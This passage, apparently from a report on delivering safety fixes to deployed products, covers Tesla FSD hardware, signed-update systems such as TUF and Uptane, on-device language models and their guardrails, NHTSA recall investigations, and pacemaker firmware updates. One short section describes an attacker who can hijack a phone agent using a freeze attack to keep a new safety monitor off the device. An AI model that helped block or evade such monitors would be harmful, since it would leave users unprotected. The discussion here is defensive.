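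In July, an analyst asked whether Tesla still planned to upgrade the cars. Musk replied that it would be "financially sensible at some point", but with a later computer than Hardware 4. The candidates were an improved version due in mid-2027 and AI5, which Tesla hoped to mass-produce later that year and would first put into its humanoid robot, according to Electrek's *Tesla still has no real plan for Hardware 3 owners promised FSD* (2026). A later computer might spare Tesla from replacing the hardware twice, but owners would wait longer.

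Before the October earnings call, shareholders voted on questions for Tesla's management. The fifth most popular was when owners would learn whether they could get new hardware for free. Lambert (2026) reports in *Tesla skipped the most important shareholder question on its earnings call* that Tesla answered lower-ranked questions but skipped this one, and that nobody mentioned Hardware 3 during the call. Elluswamy did say that unsupervised driving would reach customers' cars with version 15, around the second quarter of 2027.

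At the December meeting, an owner asked whether people with Hardware 3 could transfer their FSD purchase to a new car and get a discount on it. According to another Chinese report, 快科技's *马斯克宣布允许特斯拉HW3老车主转移FSD* (2026), Musk said yes, but again gave no amount, date or conditions, and offered no news of the micro-factories. WinFuture's *Tesla* (2026) also describes the discount only as a prospect. Two days after the meeting, Hale pointed out in *Musk Says Yes to an FSD Transfer for HW3 Owners* (2026) that Tesla's website still listed the transfer programme as having ended on 31 March.

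A transfer and a discount are worth less than a free computer, because the owner has to buy another Tesla to use them. Recall law does not cover undelivered features, so owners who want the self-driving they paid for depend mainly on Tesla's goodwill or on the class actions in the United States, China and Australia. Owners who buy a new car with Hardware 4 still have to watch the road while version 15 drives.

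## Do updates reach the devices that need them?

Tesla could send v14 Lite to cars up to seven years old because those cars still had a working update channel. Other products may have no such channel, or one that fails when it is needed.

### How an update installs

Before sending out an update, the maker signs it digitally. The maker computes a hash of the new software, which is a short number that changes if anyone alters the software, and signs the hash with a secret private key. The device holds the matching public key, which lets it check the signature but not produce one.

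*A/B (seamless) system updates*, from the Android Open Source Project, describes the way many phones install an update. These phones have two storage areas for system software, slot A and slot B. A phone running from slot A updates as follows.

1. The phone marks slot B as unusable, so that it cannot start from a half-written copy.
2. It downloads a signed list of instructions, then the data for each one, and writes the new software into B. The user can keep using the phone.
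3. It reads all of B back and compares the hashes with the expected ones.
4. It marks B as the slot to start from next time.
5. After the restart, a small program checks that the software in B is intact and marks the slot as successful.
6. If B repeatedly fails to start, the phone goes back to A, which the update never touched.

This makes it unlikely that an update will stop the phone from starting. However, the check in step 5 covers only whether the phone starts and its files are intact, so a guard model that blocks every request, or none, would pass.

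A maker could add a test of the safety measure itself. After the restart, the phone could run the new monitor on 300 stored prompts and compare its verdicts with the maker's laboratory results. This would take around 40 seconds with a classifier as fast as LiteLMGuard, which needs about 135 milliseconds per prompt. The test would show whether the monitor behaves differently on this phone's chip, but it would not reveal attacks the maker hadn't thought of.

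The old software also limits what an update can do. Android lets an update run its own program before the restart, but only with the permissions the old system grants. The Android Open Source Project warns that this step is unsuitable for one-off fixes that need permissions nobody foresaw. Some of the A320 flight computers were even more limited and could not accept new software in place at all.

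Storage is another fixed resource. Older Android phones had to store the whole update package before installing it, and some users went without updates because their phones had no room. Since Android 8.0, phones with a spare slot for updates can write the data straight into it as it arrives, which takes only about 100 KiB of temporary space. But the maker has to reserve that slot before it sells the phone.

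### What a stolen key allows

If a device trusts only one key, an attacker who steals that key and can answer the device's update requests can install anything on it. The Update Framework (TUF), an open design for update systems, limits the damage by dividing the signing among four roles, which TUF's *Roles and metadata* calls root, targets, snapshot and timestamp. The table shows what an attacker could do with all the keys of a single role.

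| Role | What it signs | Effect of theft |
|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of keys that devices should trust for each role | The thief can replace all the other keys and take over |
| Targets | The approved files and their hashes | No immediate effect, because devices also need matching snapshot and timestamp signatures |
| Snapshot | Which versions of the lists belong together | No immediate effect without the timestamp key |
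| Timestamp | A short-lived statement of which snapshot is newest | The thief can hide new updates until the old snapshot expires |

The timestamp key is needed often for signing, so it usually sits on a server connected to the internet, where it is most likely to be stolen. *ASSURED*, a 2018 paper on updates for small devices, explains that makers should store the root keys on machines with no internet connection because those keys are rarely needed.

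A role can also have several keys and require a minimum number of signatures. Suppose three people each hold a root key, any two of them can sign, and each key has a 1% chance of theft in a given year. If the thefts are independent, the chance that a thief gets at least two is

3*p*² − 2*p*³ = 3 × 0.01² − 2 × 0.01³ ≈ 0.03%

Requiring two of three keys to sign an update carries about a thirtieth of the risk of relying on a single key, and the maker can still sign after losing one. Most of this benefit disappears if all three keys are in the same safe.

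An attacker may be able to defeat a safety retrofit just by blocking the update. Someone who knows how to hijack a phone agent, for example, gains a lot by keeping the new monitor off the phone. TUF's *Security* calls this a freeze attack, in which the attacker keeps sending the device files it has already seen. TUF's signatures expire, so the device can detect that it may be missing an update, but it can't force the update through. A phone agent could then hold payments until it reaches the real server. A car would need a much more cautious response, since it might only have been parked underground for a month.

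TUF also forbids devices from accepting files older than those they have already seen, so that an attacker can't restore an old version with a known weakness. Android phones have a similar defence when they start up. According to the Android Open Source Project, they typically record the latest version in protected storage and refuse to run an older one. This can hinder a maker who wants to withdraw a bad update that started up normally. The maker has to release the old software again under a newer version number, which requires working keys and servers.

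### Updates inside a car

A modern car contains dozens of computers from different suppliers. Uptane, a version of TUF for cars, therefore uses two repositories. One holds all the approved software, and the other, called the director, specifies which software each car should install. The director's keys have to be online because it responds to cars individually, but the keys for the approved software can stay offline.

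One computer in the car, the primary, downloads the files, checks that both repositories agree and passes the files to the other computers, which check them again. An attacker who controls only the director repository can therefore choose among genuine files but cannot add a malicious one. Some genuine files are old and vulnerable, and Uptane's deployment guidance includes a section on preventing rollbacks after such a compromise.

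Some of the car's smaller computers are too weak to run the full check, and *ASSURED* notes that Uptane lets them check only the director's signatures. An attacker who controlled both the director and the car's primary computer could then give these smaller computers malicious software. This matters for the third position because the microcontrollers that could run a safety filter may have the weakest protection against a forged update.

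*Towards a Formal Verification of Secure Vehicle Software Updates* (2025) reports that many in the industry treat Uptane as the de facto standard for secure vehicle software updates. It also mentions an earlier formal analysis that found several flaws in Uptane, which the analysts reported privately to the Uptane Alliance. Outside experts can check a public design like Uptane, but a maker's private update system may have similar flaws that nobody has looked for.

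### New models and filters on phones

Google and Apple have both built ways to replace the language model on a phone, but the two work differently.

On Android, a system service called AICore stores Google's small model, Gemini Nano, and runs it for all the apps that use it. *An introduction to privacy and safety for Gemini Nano* (Zhang and Couque, 2024) describes three layers of protection. Google trains the model to be safe, includes safety data when it trains small adapters for particular apps, and filters both requests and answers. AICore has no direct internet access, so a separate open-source program downloads new models for it.

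Google's developer guide says AICore handles future versions of the model, so app makers do not have to. A single update can therefore bring a safer model to every app that uses AICore. More basic changes take longer. For example, only a full Android update can change the list of programs that may communicate directly with AICore.

When AICore installs a new model, the phone keeps the old one for up to three days, according to Google's *About Android AICore*, so that it can switch back immediately without downloading gigabytes again. Keeping both versions of a 1.5 GB model takes 3 GB of storage. A crash will usually appear within three days, but a filter failure that occurs only on rare requests probably won't, and by the time anyone notices it, the phone will have deleted the old model.

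Apple updates its model along with the operating system. Apple's *SystemLanguageModel* lists three versions, one for iOS 26.0 to 26.3, one for 26.4 and one for 27.0. The 26.4 update also changed the safety filters on phones already in use. These filters, which Apple calls guardrails, check requests and answers. According to Apple's *Foundation Models updates*, the new guardrails are less likely to block harmless content.

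Apple bundles the model with the operating system, so it can test the two together, but people who postpone the system update also postpone the safer model. Apple can send small security fixes between system updates. According to Apple's security guide, these need much less battery charge to install, and users can remove them. The guide describes them as fixes for the Safari browser and system libraries, not for language models.

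App makers have little control over these updates. In a thread on Apple's developer forum, *On-device model capabilities, limits, and versioning*, an Apple engineer confirms that an app cannot stay on an old model or check directly which one is running, though it can work out the model from the operating system version. In another thread, a developer complained that, around the release of iOS 26.5, requests that had worked for weeks began to trigger the guardrails. Apple asked for a report and did not confirm any change. One complaint is weak evidence that the guardrails changed, but the exchange shows how hard it is for an app maker to find out.

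An app maker that adds its own safety training has a larger problem, because a system update can stop that training from working. Apple lets developers train adapters for its model, and *Foundation Models adapter training* tells them to train a new one for each model version. It also states that the current training kit is the last and does not work with iOS 27. An app that relied on such an adapter to refuse dangerous requests would need another method on every phone that moves to iOS 27.

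### The size of a fix

Small fixes are easier to deliver. A soft prompt of 100 vectors with 3,072 entries each, at 16 bits or two bytes per entry, takes up

100 × 3,072 × 2 = 614,400 bytes

or about 0.6 MB. A 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits takes 1.5 GB, more than 2,400 times as much. The table compares several fixes on a connection of 10 megabits a second.

| Fix | Size | Download time |
|---|---|---|
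| Linear probe with 3,000 weights | 6 KB | under 0.01 seconds |
| Soft prompt with 100 vectors | 0.6 MB | 0.5 seconds |
| Adapter for Apple's model | 160 MB | 2 minutes |
| Llama Guard 3-1B-INT4 | 440 MB | 6 minutes |
| MobileGrail at 4 bits | about 1 GB | 13 minutes |
| New 3-billion-parameter model at 4 bits | 1.5 GB | 20 minutes |

At one megabit per second, the new model takes more than three hours to download, and many phones wait for Wi-Fi and a charger before starting a download that large. A million phones would download 1.5 petabytes in total for the new model and 0.6 terabytes for the soft prompt.

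Android can shrink an update by sending only the differences between two versions, which works well for ordinary software but much less well for retrained weights. The repair for compressed models described under the second position changed 60% of the weights, so an update containing only the changes would still be more than half the size of the model.

The comparison makes soft prompts look somewhat better than they are, because each one is trained for one exact set of weights. A maker with three model versions in use needs three soft prompts and three rounds of tests. The three prompts still total less than 2 MB, but testing them will take far longer than downloading them.

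### How many devices a fix reaches

The completion rates of Tesla's storage-chip and overheating recalls (87% in almost five years and 90% in under three months) understate the advantage of an over-the-air fix, because they leave out how long the other cars waited. Assume that repairs proceeded steadily between the dates in Tesla's reports. Adding up the unrepaired share over time gives

waiting time per car ≈ Σ (average share still unrepaired × years)

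This comes to about two years per car for the storage chips by the end of 2025, and less than three months for the overheating recall, even counting the last 10% of cars, which took up to two years. The comparison is a little unfair to the workshop recall of the storage chips, since most owners already had updates that reduced the danger. Both recalls also come from one company whose cars are nearly all connected.

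Many cars have had no connection for receiving updates. In July 2015, two security researchers took control of a moving Jeep Cherokee through its mobile internet link. Fiat Chrysler recalled 1.4 million vehicles and mailed owners the fix on a USB stick, which they could plug in themselves or take to a dealer. Installing it themselves spared owners a workshop visit, but they had to open the letter and follow the instructions. Mailing the fix may also have led some owners to trust any USB stick that comes in the post, which makes it more important for the car to check an update's signature.

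Without waiting for the sticks, the company had the attack route blocked inside the mobile network, which took effect without any action by owners. This is the fourth position applied to a security flaw. It worked because the attack had to pass through a network that someone else could filter. The same approach would not fix a driving model that misjudges a log, because that error does not pass through a network.

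Even a connected car can fail to benefit from an update, or be harmed by one. In November 2023, an update from the electric carmaker Rivian left the central screens of some cars unusable. Wassym Bensaid, Rivian's head of software, explained that staff had sent out the wrong build, with the wrong security certificates, instead of the one the company had tested.

In October 2025, an over-the-air update left some Jeep Wrangler 4xe hybrids without drive power, in some cases while they were moving. Jeep withdrew the update and sent out a fix. A check right after restarting, like the one Android phones run, can easily miss such a fault, because the car starts normally and fails only on the road. A car therefore also needs a way to return to the old software later, when it is parked.

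Failed installations are usually a smaller problem than missing support. Suppose a maker still supports 80% of its devices, and 90% of those install a fix within three months. The fix then reaches

0.80 × 0.90 = 72%

of all devices. If the maker persuades nearly everyone with a supported device to update, so that 99% do, the total rises to 79%. If it instead extends support to every device and the installation rate stays the same, the total rises to 90%. These figures are invented, but a maker that reports a 99% success rate may be counting only the devices that it still supports.

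### Devices without a working channel

A device can go without a fix because its maker doesn't send one. In September 2025, security researchers disclosed a flaw in the Bluetooth setup of several Unitree robots, including walking and humanoid models, that let someone nearby take control. They had reported it to Unitree months earlier and said the company had stopped answering them. After the disclosure, Unitree announced that it had completed most of the fixes and would send them out soon. The robots could already receive updates, so the delay came from Unitree's response to the report.

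Protections against stolen keys make it harder to update a robot after its maker drops the product or goes bankrupt. A robot that accepts only updates signed by the maker will reject a fix from anyone else, however good it is. The maker could prevent this by arranging for another company to take over the keys, or by letting owners unlock the robot when support ends. Unlocking would let owners install fixes written by volunteers, but it would also let them remove the existing safety measures.

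Some robots and local agents are offline on purpose. A factory may keep a robot off the internet to protect it from attacks, and people often run agents at home for privacy. These devices can still take an update from a USB stick or over a cable, as the Jeeps and most of the A320s did, if somebody learns about the fix and installs it. To notify owners, the maker needs a list of them, and many sellers of home robots have no record of who bought one second-hand.

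Owners who have altered their devices may not be able to install a fix even if they want it. An update that contains only differences works only if the existing files are exactly as the maker left them. If an owner has changed one, the result won't match the expected hash and the installation fails. The device can then try the full package, but that will probably erase the owner's changes, so someone who depends on them has a good reason to refuse the update.

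Downloaded models are the hardest to update. A person can copy an open model's weights to a laptop and run them with free software. The model's publisher can release a safer version, but it can't replace the copies people already have and usually doesn't know who has them. Many of these copies are modified versions that other people have quantized or retrained and then published. If a flaw came from the retraining, the original publisher may have nothing to fix.

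Someone may still be responsible for part of the system. The program that runs the model may update itself and could gain a monitor that works with any model, as could the browser or payment app through which a local agent acts. An app can also bring its own model. Since June 2026, Apple has allowed apps to use any language model through the same programming framework as its own, but it documents the guardrails as a feature of its own model. An app maker that uses another model should assume it has to supply the filters too.

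A determined user can replace the program as well as the model, so these measures don't stop deliberate misuse. They can protect people who unknowingly downloaded a flawed model, as long as the surrounding software still gets updates.

### Staged release and the cost of waiting

A maker can limit the harm from a bad update by sending it to a few devices first and watching them. Apple's *Updating prompts for new model versions* suggests this for apps that load their prompts from a server. The app maker can try a new prompt on a small group and withdraw it if something goes wrong. A prompt written into the app can't be changed until the next release.

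The earlier rule for testing a retrained model also gives the size of the first group. If a fault affects a share *p* of devices, the chance of seeing it at least once among *n* randomly chosen devices is 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing a fault that affects one device in 1,000, the maker needs

*n* = ln 0.05 ÷ ln 0.999 ≈ 3,000

This assumes the maker notices every failure. A phone that won't start is hard to overlook, but a monitor that wrongly lets something through leaves no obvious trace. If the maker notices only one failure in ten, it needs about 30,000 devices.

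The choice of devices for an early update can matter more than their number. Suppose a fault affects one in 50 of the oldest devices and no others, and the oldest devices make up 5% of the total, so the overall rate is one in 1,000. A maker that includes 150 of the oldest devices has the same 95% chance of seeing the fault as one that updates 3,000 devices at random. This is encouraging for retrofits, because makers can choose the devices most likely to fail, which are those with worn cooling, full storage and slow chips. Volunteers for early updates tend to own newer devices, so a trial that relies on them may miss the fault.

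While the maker watches the first group to get an update, all other devices keep the old fault. If an update for a million phones has a 5% chance of containing an error that disables one phone in 1,000, releasing it to everyone at once would disable an expected 50 phones. Updating 3,000 phones first and waiting a week reduces the expected number to about 3, most of which comes from the chance that the error goes unnoticed.

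If the flaw the update is meant to correct harms one user in 10,000 every year, a week's delay means about two more people harmed. The delay is worthwhile if the harm is an embarrassing answer from a chatbot, because it spares 47 people a dead phone. If the flaw causes serious injuries, the maker should probably release the update faster and accept more disabled phones. If attackers are already using the flaw against one phone in 1,000 every day, a week's delay means about 7,000 victims and is very hard to defend.

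A maker can also switch off the dangerous function on every device while it tests the full fix on a small group of them. This restriction is itself an update and can go wrong, for example if a car loses a function mid-journey, but a single setting is easier to test and reverse than a new model.

Small makers cannot rely on staged rollouts as much as large ones can. A company with 2,000 home robots in use has only an 86% chance of seeing a fault that affects one robot in 1,000, even after updating all of them. It would do better to buy back a few dozen worn robots and test each update on those first.

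## Do software recalls remove the hazard? Driver-assistance systems

An update can install correctly on every car and still leave people in danger. In December 2023, Tesla recalled 2,031,220 US cars because Autopilot, its driver-assistance system, did too little to keep drivers attentive. The remedy was an over-the-air update. NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026) shows that 90% of the cars had it by the end of March 2024 and 98.8% by the end of 2025. But in April 2024, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the update worked.

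### The Autopilot recall

Tesla's Autopilot combines cruise control, which keeps a distance from the car ahead, with steering that keeps the car in its lane. The driver has to watch the road throughout. Before the recall, NHTSA reviewed 956 crashes (*Autopilot System Driver Controls*, 2024). It set aside 489, for example because another driver was at fault or there was too little data. In 211 of the remaining 467, the front of the Tesla hit something in its path. In another 145, the car left a slippery road. In the other 111, the driver had accidentally switched off the automatic steering, often with a small movement of the wheel, while the cruise control kept running.

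The frontal crashes killed 14 people. NHTSA's *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024) estimates how long an attentive driver would have seen the hazard before impact in 109 of them, and in 59 it was at least five seconds. Five seconds is enough to stop for a stationary obstacle at 30 metres a second, because a driver who reacts within two seconds and brakes at 6 m/s² needs 135 metres, which the car would cover in 4.5 seconds without braking. Yet in 82% of the 135 incidents with usable records, the driver braked less than a second before impact or not at all.

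These drivers had passed Tesla's attention checks. NHTSA concluded that Autopilot encouraged a lot of trust but had weak checks. Rival systems let a driver adjust the steering and then resumed by themselves, while Autopilot resisted the driver's steering and then switched its own steering off.

The update had five parts.

| Problem | Change |
|---|---|
| Drivers switch off the steering without noticing | An optional setting in which overriding the steering also switches off the cruise control |
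| Drivers use Autopilot off the highway | Stricter attention checks near traffic controls |
| Drivers stop watching right after switching Autopilot on | More monitoring in the first moments |
| Drivers repeatedly ignore warnings | A one-week suspension after three or five forced shutdowns, depending on whether the car has a cabin camera |
| Warnings are easy to miss | Larger text, higher on the screen, in the Model 3 and Model Y |

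None of this looks demanding for the cars' computers. The cabin camera, which a software update cannot add, was probably the more important hardware limit.

### Crashes after the update

When it opened the inquiry, NHTSA knew of 20 crashes in cars that already had the update. Nine were frontal, six happened on slippery roads and five followed an accidental override, so all three kinds of crash had continued. NHTSA's *Recall 23V838 Remedy Effectiveness* (2024) lists no injuries from these crashes.

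NHTSA's *Information Request ID RQ24009* (2024), a letter to Tesla, raises further doubts. With the cabin camera covered, NHTSA's testers found no difference between the old and new software in when warnings began. This suggests the update does little in cars with a blocked camera, and perhaps in cars with no camera. The setting meant to prevent accidental overrides was off by default in cars already on the road, and drivers could change it while driving. Tesla had also altered the sensitivity of the extra monitoring after the recall, so the remedy was changing while NHTSA was trying to assess it.

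NHTSA asked why two other updates, one to address skidding and one to address high-speed crashes in turn lanes, were not part of the recall. Whether an update is part of a recall matters to outsiders because manufacturers file public completion reports for recalls but not for ordinary updates.

Tesla's answers were due by 1 July 2024. NHTSA (2024) later gave the company until 28 August to answer a question about its use of research on human behaviour. NHTSA still does not appear to have published a conclusion, more than two and a half years after it opened the inquiry.

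### A monitor for cameras that cannot see

The other investigation concerns FSD, Tesla's more capable package. In mid-2021, Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, so it built a monitor to detect when glare, fog or dust impairs the cameras and to warn the driver. Tesla sent this monitor to existing cars as a software update, which made it a safety retrofit.

On 28 November 2023, a Tesla using FSD in poor visibility was in a fatal crash. Tesla filed its report on the crash on 27 June 2024 and began work on a better monitor the next day. NHTSA opened an investigation in October 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in March 2026. KSL's *US agency upgrades probe into 3.2 million Tesla vehicles over self-driving crashes* describes this as a required step before the agency can seek a recall.

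By then NHTSA had linked nine crashes to the fault and was examining six more incidents. According to NHTSA's *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), the monitor either missed the poor visibility or gave no alert until just before the crash. In some of the crashes, FSD had also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

By the calculation above, a driver at 30 metres a second needs a warning about 4.5 seconds before reaching a stationary obstacle. If the warning comes one second before impact, the car is only 30 metres away and will hit the obstacle while the driver is still reacting. The monitor therefore has to warn the driver before FSD loses track of a car. It has to do so whenever the cameras could no longer detect a car in time, even if the road seems empty.

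NHTSA has not explained at which step the seconds were lost. In a July 2026 letter, *Information Request ID EA26002-01*, it asked Tesla to time each step, from when fog or glare comes into view to when the monitor recognises it, alerts the driver and hands over control. It also asked for the confidence level at which the monitor raises an alert. A lower threshold would produce earlier warnings but also more of them in harmless haze. NHTSA wants to know whether Tesla's efforts to reduce false alarms made the monitor miss more real problems.

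A warning also has to get the driver's attention. In 2024, Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime. A driver looking away from the screen will probably miss a silent message, though Tesla may have had evidence that drivers were tired of the chime. Tesla's publicity can weaken a warning too. The letter quotes a company post saying that FSD "can drive in whiteout conditions".

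In its own analysis, Tesla found that the newer monitor "may have affected" three of the nine crashes. That is weaker than saying the monitor would have prevented them, and it implies the other six would have happened anyway. In March, NHTSA still did not know when Tesla had released the newer monitor or which cars had it. Tesla also said gaps in its data had kept it from consistently identifying all such crashes, so there may have been more than nine.

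A further fix may depend on a car's hardware. NHTSA notes that Tesla told investors in April 2025 that "direct photon-counting", a way of processing camera signals, eliminates the problem with glare. In its July letter, the agency asks which hardware versions can use it.

Tesla's reply was due on 12 August 2026. Neither the reply nor a decision appears to be public. According to Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD*, NHTSA usually completes such an analysis within 18 months, which would mean by September 2027.

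### Crashes per mile

The most direct measure of a remedy is how far it lowers the crash rate:

rate ratio = (crashes after ÷ miles after) ÷ (crashes before ÷ miles before)

A ratio of 0.5 means the rate has halved. The rate should use only miles driven with the system on. A good study also counts crashes in manual driving, because a remedy that annoys drivers into switching the system off may only shift crashes to manual driving. The study needs a fixed rule for crashes that happen just after the system stops. In its 2024 letter, NHTSA counts a crash if Autopilot was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it. Without such a rule, most crashes after an accidental override would not be counted.

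A simple comparison of Autopilot crashes before and after the recall can easily mislead. In the year to August 2023, NHTSA counted 216 crashes of the three kinds, or 18 a month. After the recall, it counted 20 in about four and a half months, or fewer than five a month. On this comparison, the remedy seems to have prevented three quarters of the crashes.

Chance alone would not explain such a drop. With 216 crashes before and 20 after, the 95% margin on the ratio is a factor of

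exp(1.96 × √(1/216 + 1/20)) ≈ 1.6

in either direction. If monthly mileage had stayed the same and both counts were complete, the true ratio would lie between about 0.16 and 0.40.

But the counts are not comparable, so the apparent drop of three quarters is not a usable estimate. The later count was preliminary and included only cars with the remedy, which many cars did not have for part of that period. Reports can also arrive late, and the one on the fatal FSD crash was seven months late. Tesla's automatic crash data come largely from crashes that set off airbags or similar devices, but only 18% of US crashes reported to police set off an airbag. Tesla has also not published the mileage that NHTSA requested.

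### Comparable cars without the update

Even in a sound before-and-after comparison, better weather or another update can produce a change that looks like the effect of the remedy. As with the overheating of Hardware 3, the solution is to compare the change in cars that have received the remedy with the change in cars still waiting for it.

This works only while enough similar cars are still waiting for the remedy. At the end of 2025, 23,728 cars in the Autopilot recall had no recorded remedy. Many of them are probably parked, damaged or offline, so they are a poor comparison for cars in daily use.

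A maker could plan the comparison by sending the update to a randomly chosen half of the cars first and to the rest a month later. The delay leaves the second half exposed to the hazard for longer, which is easier to justify when the remedy's benefit is uncertain, as with larger warning text, than when the remedy surely works.

### Changes in driver behaviour

Changes in driver behaviour can reveal a recall's effect sooner than crash rates can. NHTSA could repeat its analysis of how long hazards were visible, using crashes that happened after the recall, and would need no mileage data. If drivers had become more attentive, the share of frontal crashes in which the hazard was visible for at least five seconds should be lower than the earlier 54%. But with nine frontal crashes after the recall, about five would be expected at the old share, and even three could easily be chance.

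Counting warnings gives more data but can be badly misleading. In *Finding windows of opportunity*, Mueller, Gershon and colleagues (2025) followed 14 people who were new to driver assistance as they drove a Tesla Model 3 for a month. The car judged attention only by the force of the driver's hands on the wheel. According to Quartz, initial reminders rose by 26% between the first and fourth weeks, while escalated warnings fell by 64%. The drivers had learned to nudge the wheel before the warnings escalated, and they began taking their hands off again sooner after each warning.

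A maker that counted only escalated warnings would have recorded a big improvement. A cabin camera that tracks the driver's eyes is a better way to measure attention, if nothing blocks it. Even careful observation may not isolate the effect of an update. IIHS's *Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* describes a study of Volvo drivers in which researchers saw differences between three groups but could not say whether software changes had caused them.

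### How many miles a rare crash requires

Suppose a remedy divides the crash rate by *k*, and the cars drive equally far before and after it. For an 80% chance of detecting the improvement at the usual 95% confidence level, the number of crashes in the earlier period must be about

(2.8 ÷ ln *k*)² × (1 + *k*)

If a remedy halves the rate, *k* is 2 and the answer is 49. The table converts this into miles for three invented crash rates, assuming two million cars that each drive 200 miles a month with the system on.

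| Crash rate before the remedy | Miles needed in each period | Time needed in each period |
|---|---|---|
| One per 2 million miles | 98 million | about a week |
| One per 100 million miles | 4.9 billion | about a year |
| One per billion miles | 49 billion | about 10 years |

Tesla could therefore measure a remedy's effect on minor crashes quickly, but it would take longer to measure the effect on most fatal crashes. A company with 2,000 robots could not measure either effect by counting crashes.

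For rare crashes, a maker can use the replay test suggested for v14 Lite with scenes of fog, glare and dust, and count how often the old and new monitors would have warned the driver at least 4.5 seconds before an obstacle. A few hundred varied scenes would be enough to reveal a large difference. The test doesn't measure how drivers respond to the alert, so the maker would also have to observe that, perhaps in a driving simulator.

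### What the public data can and cannot show

Public data on the Autopilot recall show that nearly every recalled car has the update and that the crashes it was supposed to prevent still happen. The update therefore did not eliminate the hazard. It may have reduced the hazard a great deal or hardly at all.

Less data is available on the visibility monitor, because no public source gives the number of cars with the newer version. The only estimate of its benefit is Tesla's, that it could have affected three of nine crashes. If the newer monitor prevented a third of such crashes, *k* would be 1.5, and confirming that would take about 119 crashes in the earlier period. Even if the nine known crashes were a random sample, the share that the monitor could affect might be anywhere from 7% to 70%.

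Neither case shows that an old computer was too weak to run the fix. NHTSA found the Autopilot pattern on every hardware version, and Tesla could have gone further with the same hardware, for example by blocking Autopilot on roads it was not designed for. The continuing crashes therefore support restricting the system more than they support replacing the computer.

Poor visibility is more of a hardware problem, specifically a sensor problem. A faster computer would not help if the cameras pick up only fog, and a software update cannot add radar to a car built without it. NHTSA has asked Tesla for everything related to an internal document titled "Radar Saves Us". Without new sensors, Tesla can still make FSD slow down or hand over control earlier, if the monitor detects the conditions in time.

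### Quick repeated updates

A maker can reply that judging one update in isolation makes no sense. If the first version helps somewhat and the maker keeps improving it, people may be safer than if they wait for a perfect remedy.

Suppose a fault injures 100 people a year, and a perfect remedy would take one year to develop. Waiting for it costs 100 injuries. If the maker instead releases an update every three months, starting after the first three, and each removes a share *x* of the remaining harm, the total number of injuries is

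25 + 25(1 − *x*) + 25(1 − *x*)² + … = 25 ÷ *x*

With *x* at 40%, this comes to about 63 injuries, so repeated updates are clearly better than waiting. With *x* at 10%, it comes to 250. To do better than waiting, each update has to remove at least a quarter of the remaining harm, and a maker cannot know whether it does without measuring the effect. The maker can also release quick updates while it develops the full remedy, which is better than either course alone if the updates do no harm and don't delay the remedy.

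Tesla's record gives this argument some support. Owners of 2021 and 2022 cars complained that their cars braked hard for no reason, and Tesla released two updates in early 2022 to fix the problem. NHTSA's *Unexpected Brake Activation* (2026) reports that incidents fell to 45 in 2024, 19 in 2025 and 3 in the first half of 2026. But complaints had also risen and fallen with news coverage, so the drop partly reflects how many people thought to complain. NHTSA found no collisions and closed the case in June 2026, citing the low danger to drivers.

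NHTSA had closed another case that April, about a feature that lets owners move a parked car by phone. Insurance Journal's *NHTSA Ends Probe Into Tesla Remote Driving Feature After Software Updates* (2026) reports about 100 crashes and no injuries. The reason was again that incidents were few and minor, according to *Tesla Smart Summon investigation closed by NHTSA* (2026). Repeated updates are a sensible way to fix faults that dent bumpers, but they are harder to defend when each failed fix can lead to a death. CBT News' *NHTSA closes probe into Tesla Actually Smart Summon*, for instance, cites NHTSA as saying that most of the known school-bus violations by Waymo's cars happened after the software remedy for them.

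Frequent updates also make their own effects harder to measure. If Tesla changes the monitor every month, the data on a type of crash that takes a year to measure will cover a dozen versions, some of which may be worse than the one before. A maker can reduce this problem by leaving the monitor unchanged for several months while it updates everything else, and by publishing the version and mileage for each period. It should still update the monitor sooner if it finds a serious fault.

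## Can installing the fix do more harm than waiting? Medical devices

Even a good update can do harm while it is being installed. A pacemaker has to keep a heart beating while a clinician replaces its software, so makers and regulators of medical devices have had to compare the danger of a fault with the danger of fixing it. They have published figures for both.

The clearest precedents involve ordinary software in heart implants from Abbott and Boston Scientific and in insulin pumps from Medtronic and Tandem. The evidence on AI comes from two studies of recalls and from US rules on updating medical AI.

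### Abbott's 2017 pacemaker update

In August 2017, Abbott released new firmware, the software built into a device's hardware, for pacemakers that communicate by radio, including 465,000 implanted in the United States. The FDA, which regulates medical devices in the US, treated the update as a recall. It warned in a notice, reproduced in CenterWatch's *Abbott addresses pacemaker hacking fears*, that an attacker could drain a pacemaker's battery or make it pace the heart wrongly. The attacker would have to be highly skilled and near the patient, according to CISA's *Abbott Laboratories’ Accent/Anthem, Accent MRI, Assurity/Allure, and Assurity MRI Pacemaker Vulnerabilities* (2017), a US government security advisory. Nobody knew of a patient harmed this way.

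The update required a visit to a clinic, where a clinician held a wand over the implant for about three minutes. During that time the pacemaker ran in a backup mode that paces at 67 beats a minute, then returned to its earlier settings. Abbott's letter to doctors, *Important Cybersecurity Advisory* (2017), lists failure rates from the company's previous firmware updates. Multiplying each rate by 465,000 gives the expected number of failures if every US patient had the update.

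| Malfunction | Published rate | Expected number in 465,000 devices |
|---|---|---|
| Incomplete update, old firmware reloaded | 0.161% | 749 |
| Loss of programmed settings | 0.023% | 107 |
| Complete loss of function | 0.003% | 14 |

An incomplete update leaves the patient no worse off. Lost settings are a small problem if the clinician has recorded them first, as Abbott advised. The 14 complete failures could be fatal in patients whose hearts barely beat without pacing. For these patients, Abbott suggested doing the update in a hospital or clinic with temporary pacing and a replacement pacemaker at hand.

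Both Abbott and the FDA advised against removing the pacemakers as a precaution. Replacing one means surgery, with a risk of infection and bleeding. If 1% of operations led to a serious complication (an assumed figure), replacing all 465,000 pacemakers would cause 4,650 serious complications, over 300 times the expected number of complete failures from the update. Patients would also have stayed at risk while the company built new pacemakers and doctors implanted them, as *The Case for a Hippocratic Oath for Connected Medical Devices* points out.

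### What the update did in practice

Abbott's forecast held up well. *Radiofrequency remote monitor software patch update without cybersecurity implantable cardioverter-defibrillator firmware update* (Qian, Channels and colleagues, 2022) cites a count of 9 replacements among 220,500 updated pacemakers. The 9 replaced pacemakers had become stuck in backup mode, which is less serious than losing all function. At the published rate of 0.003%, about 7 of the 220,500 would have failed completely.

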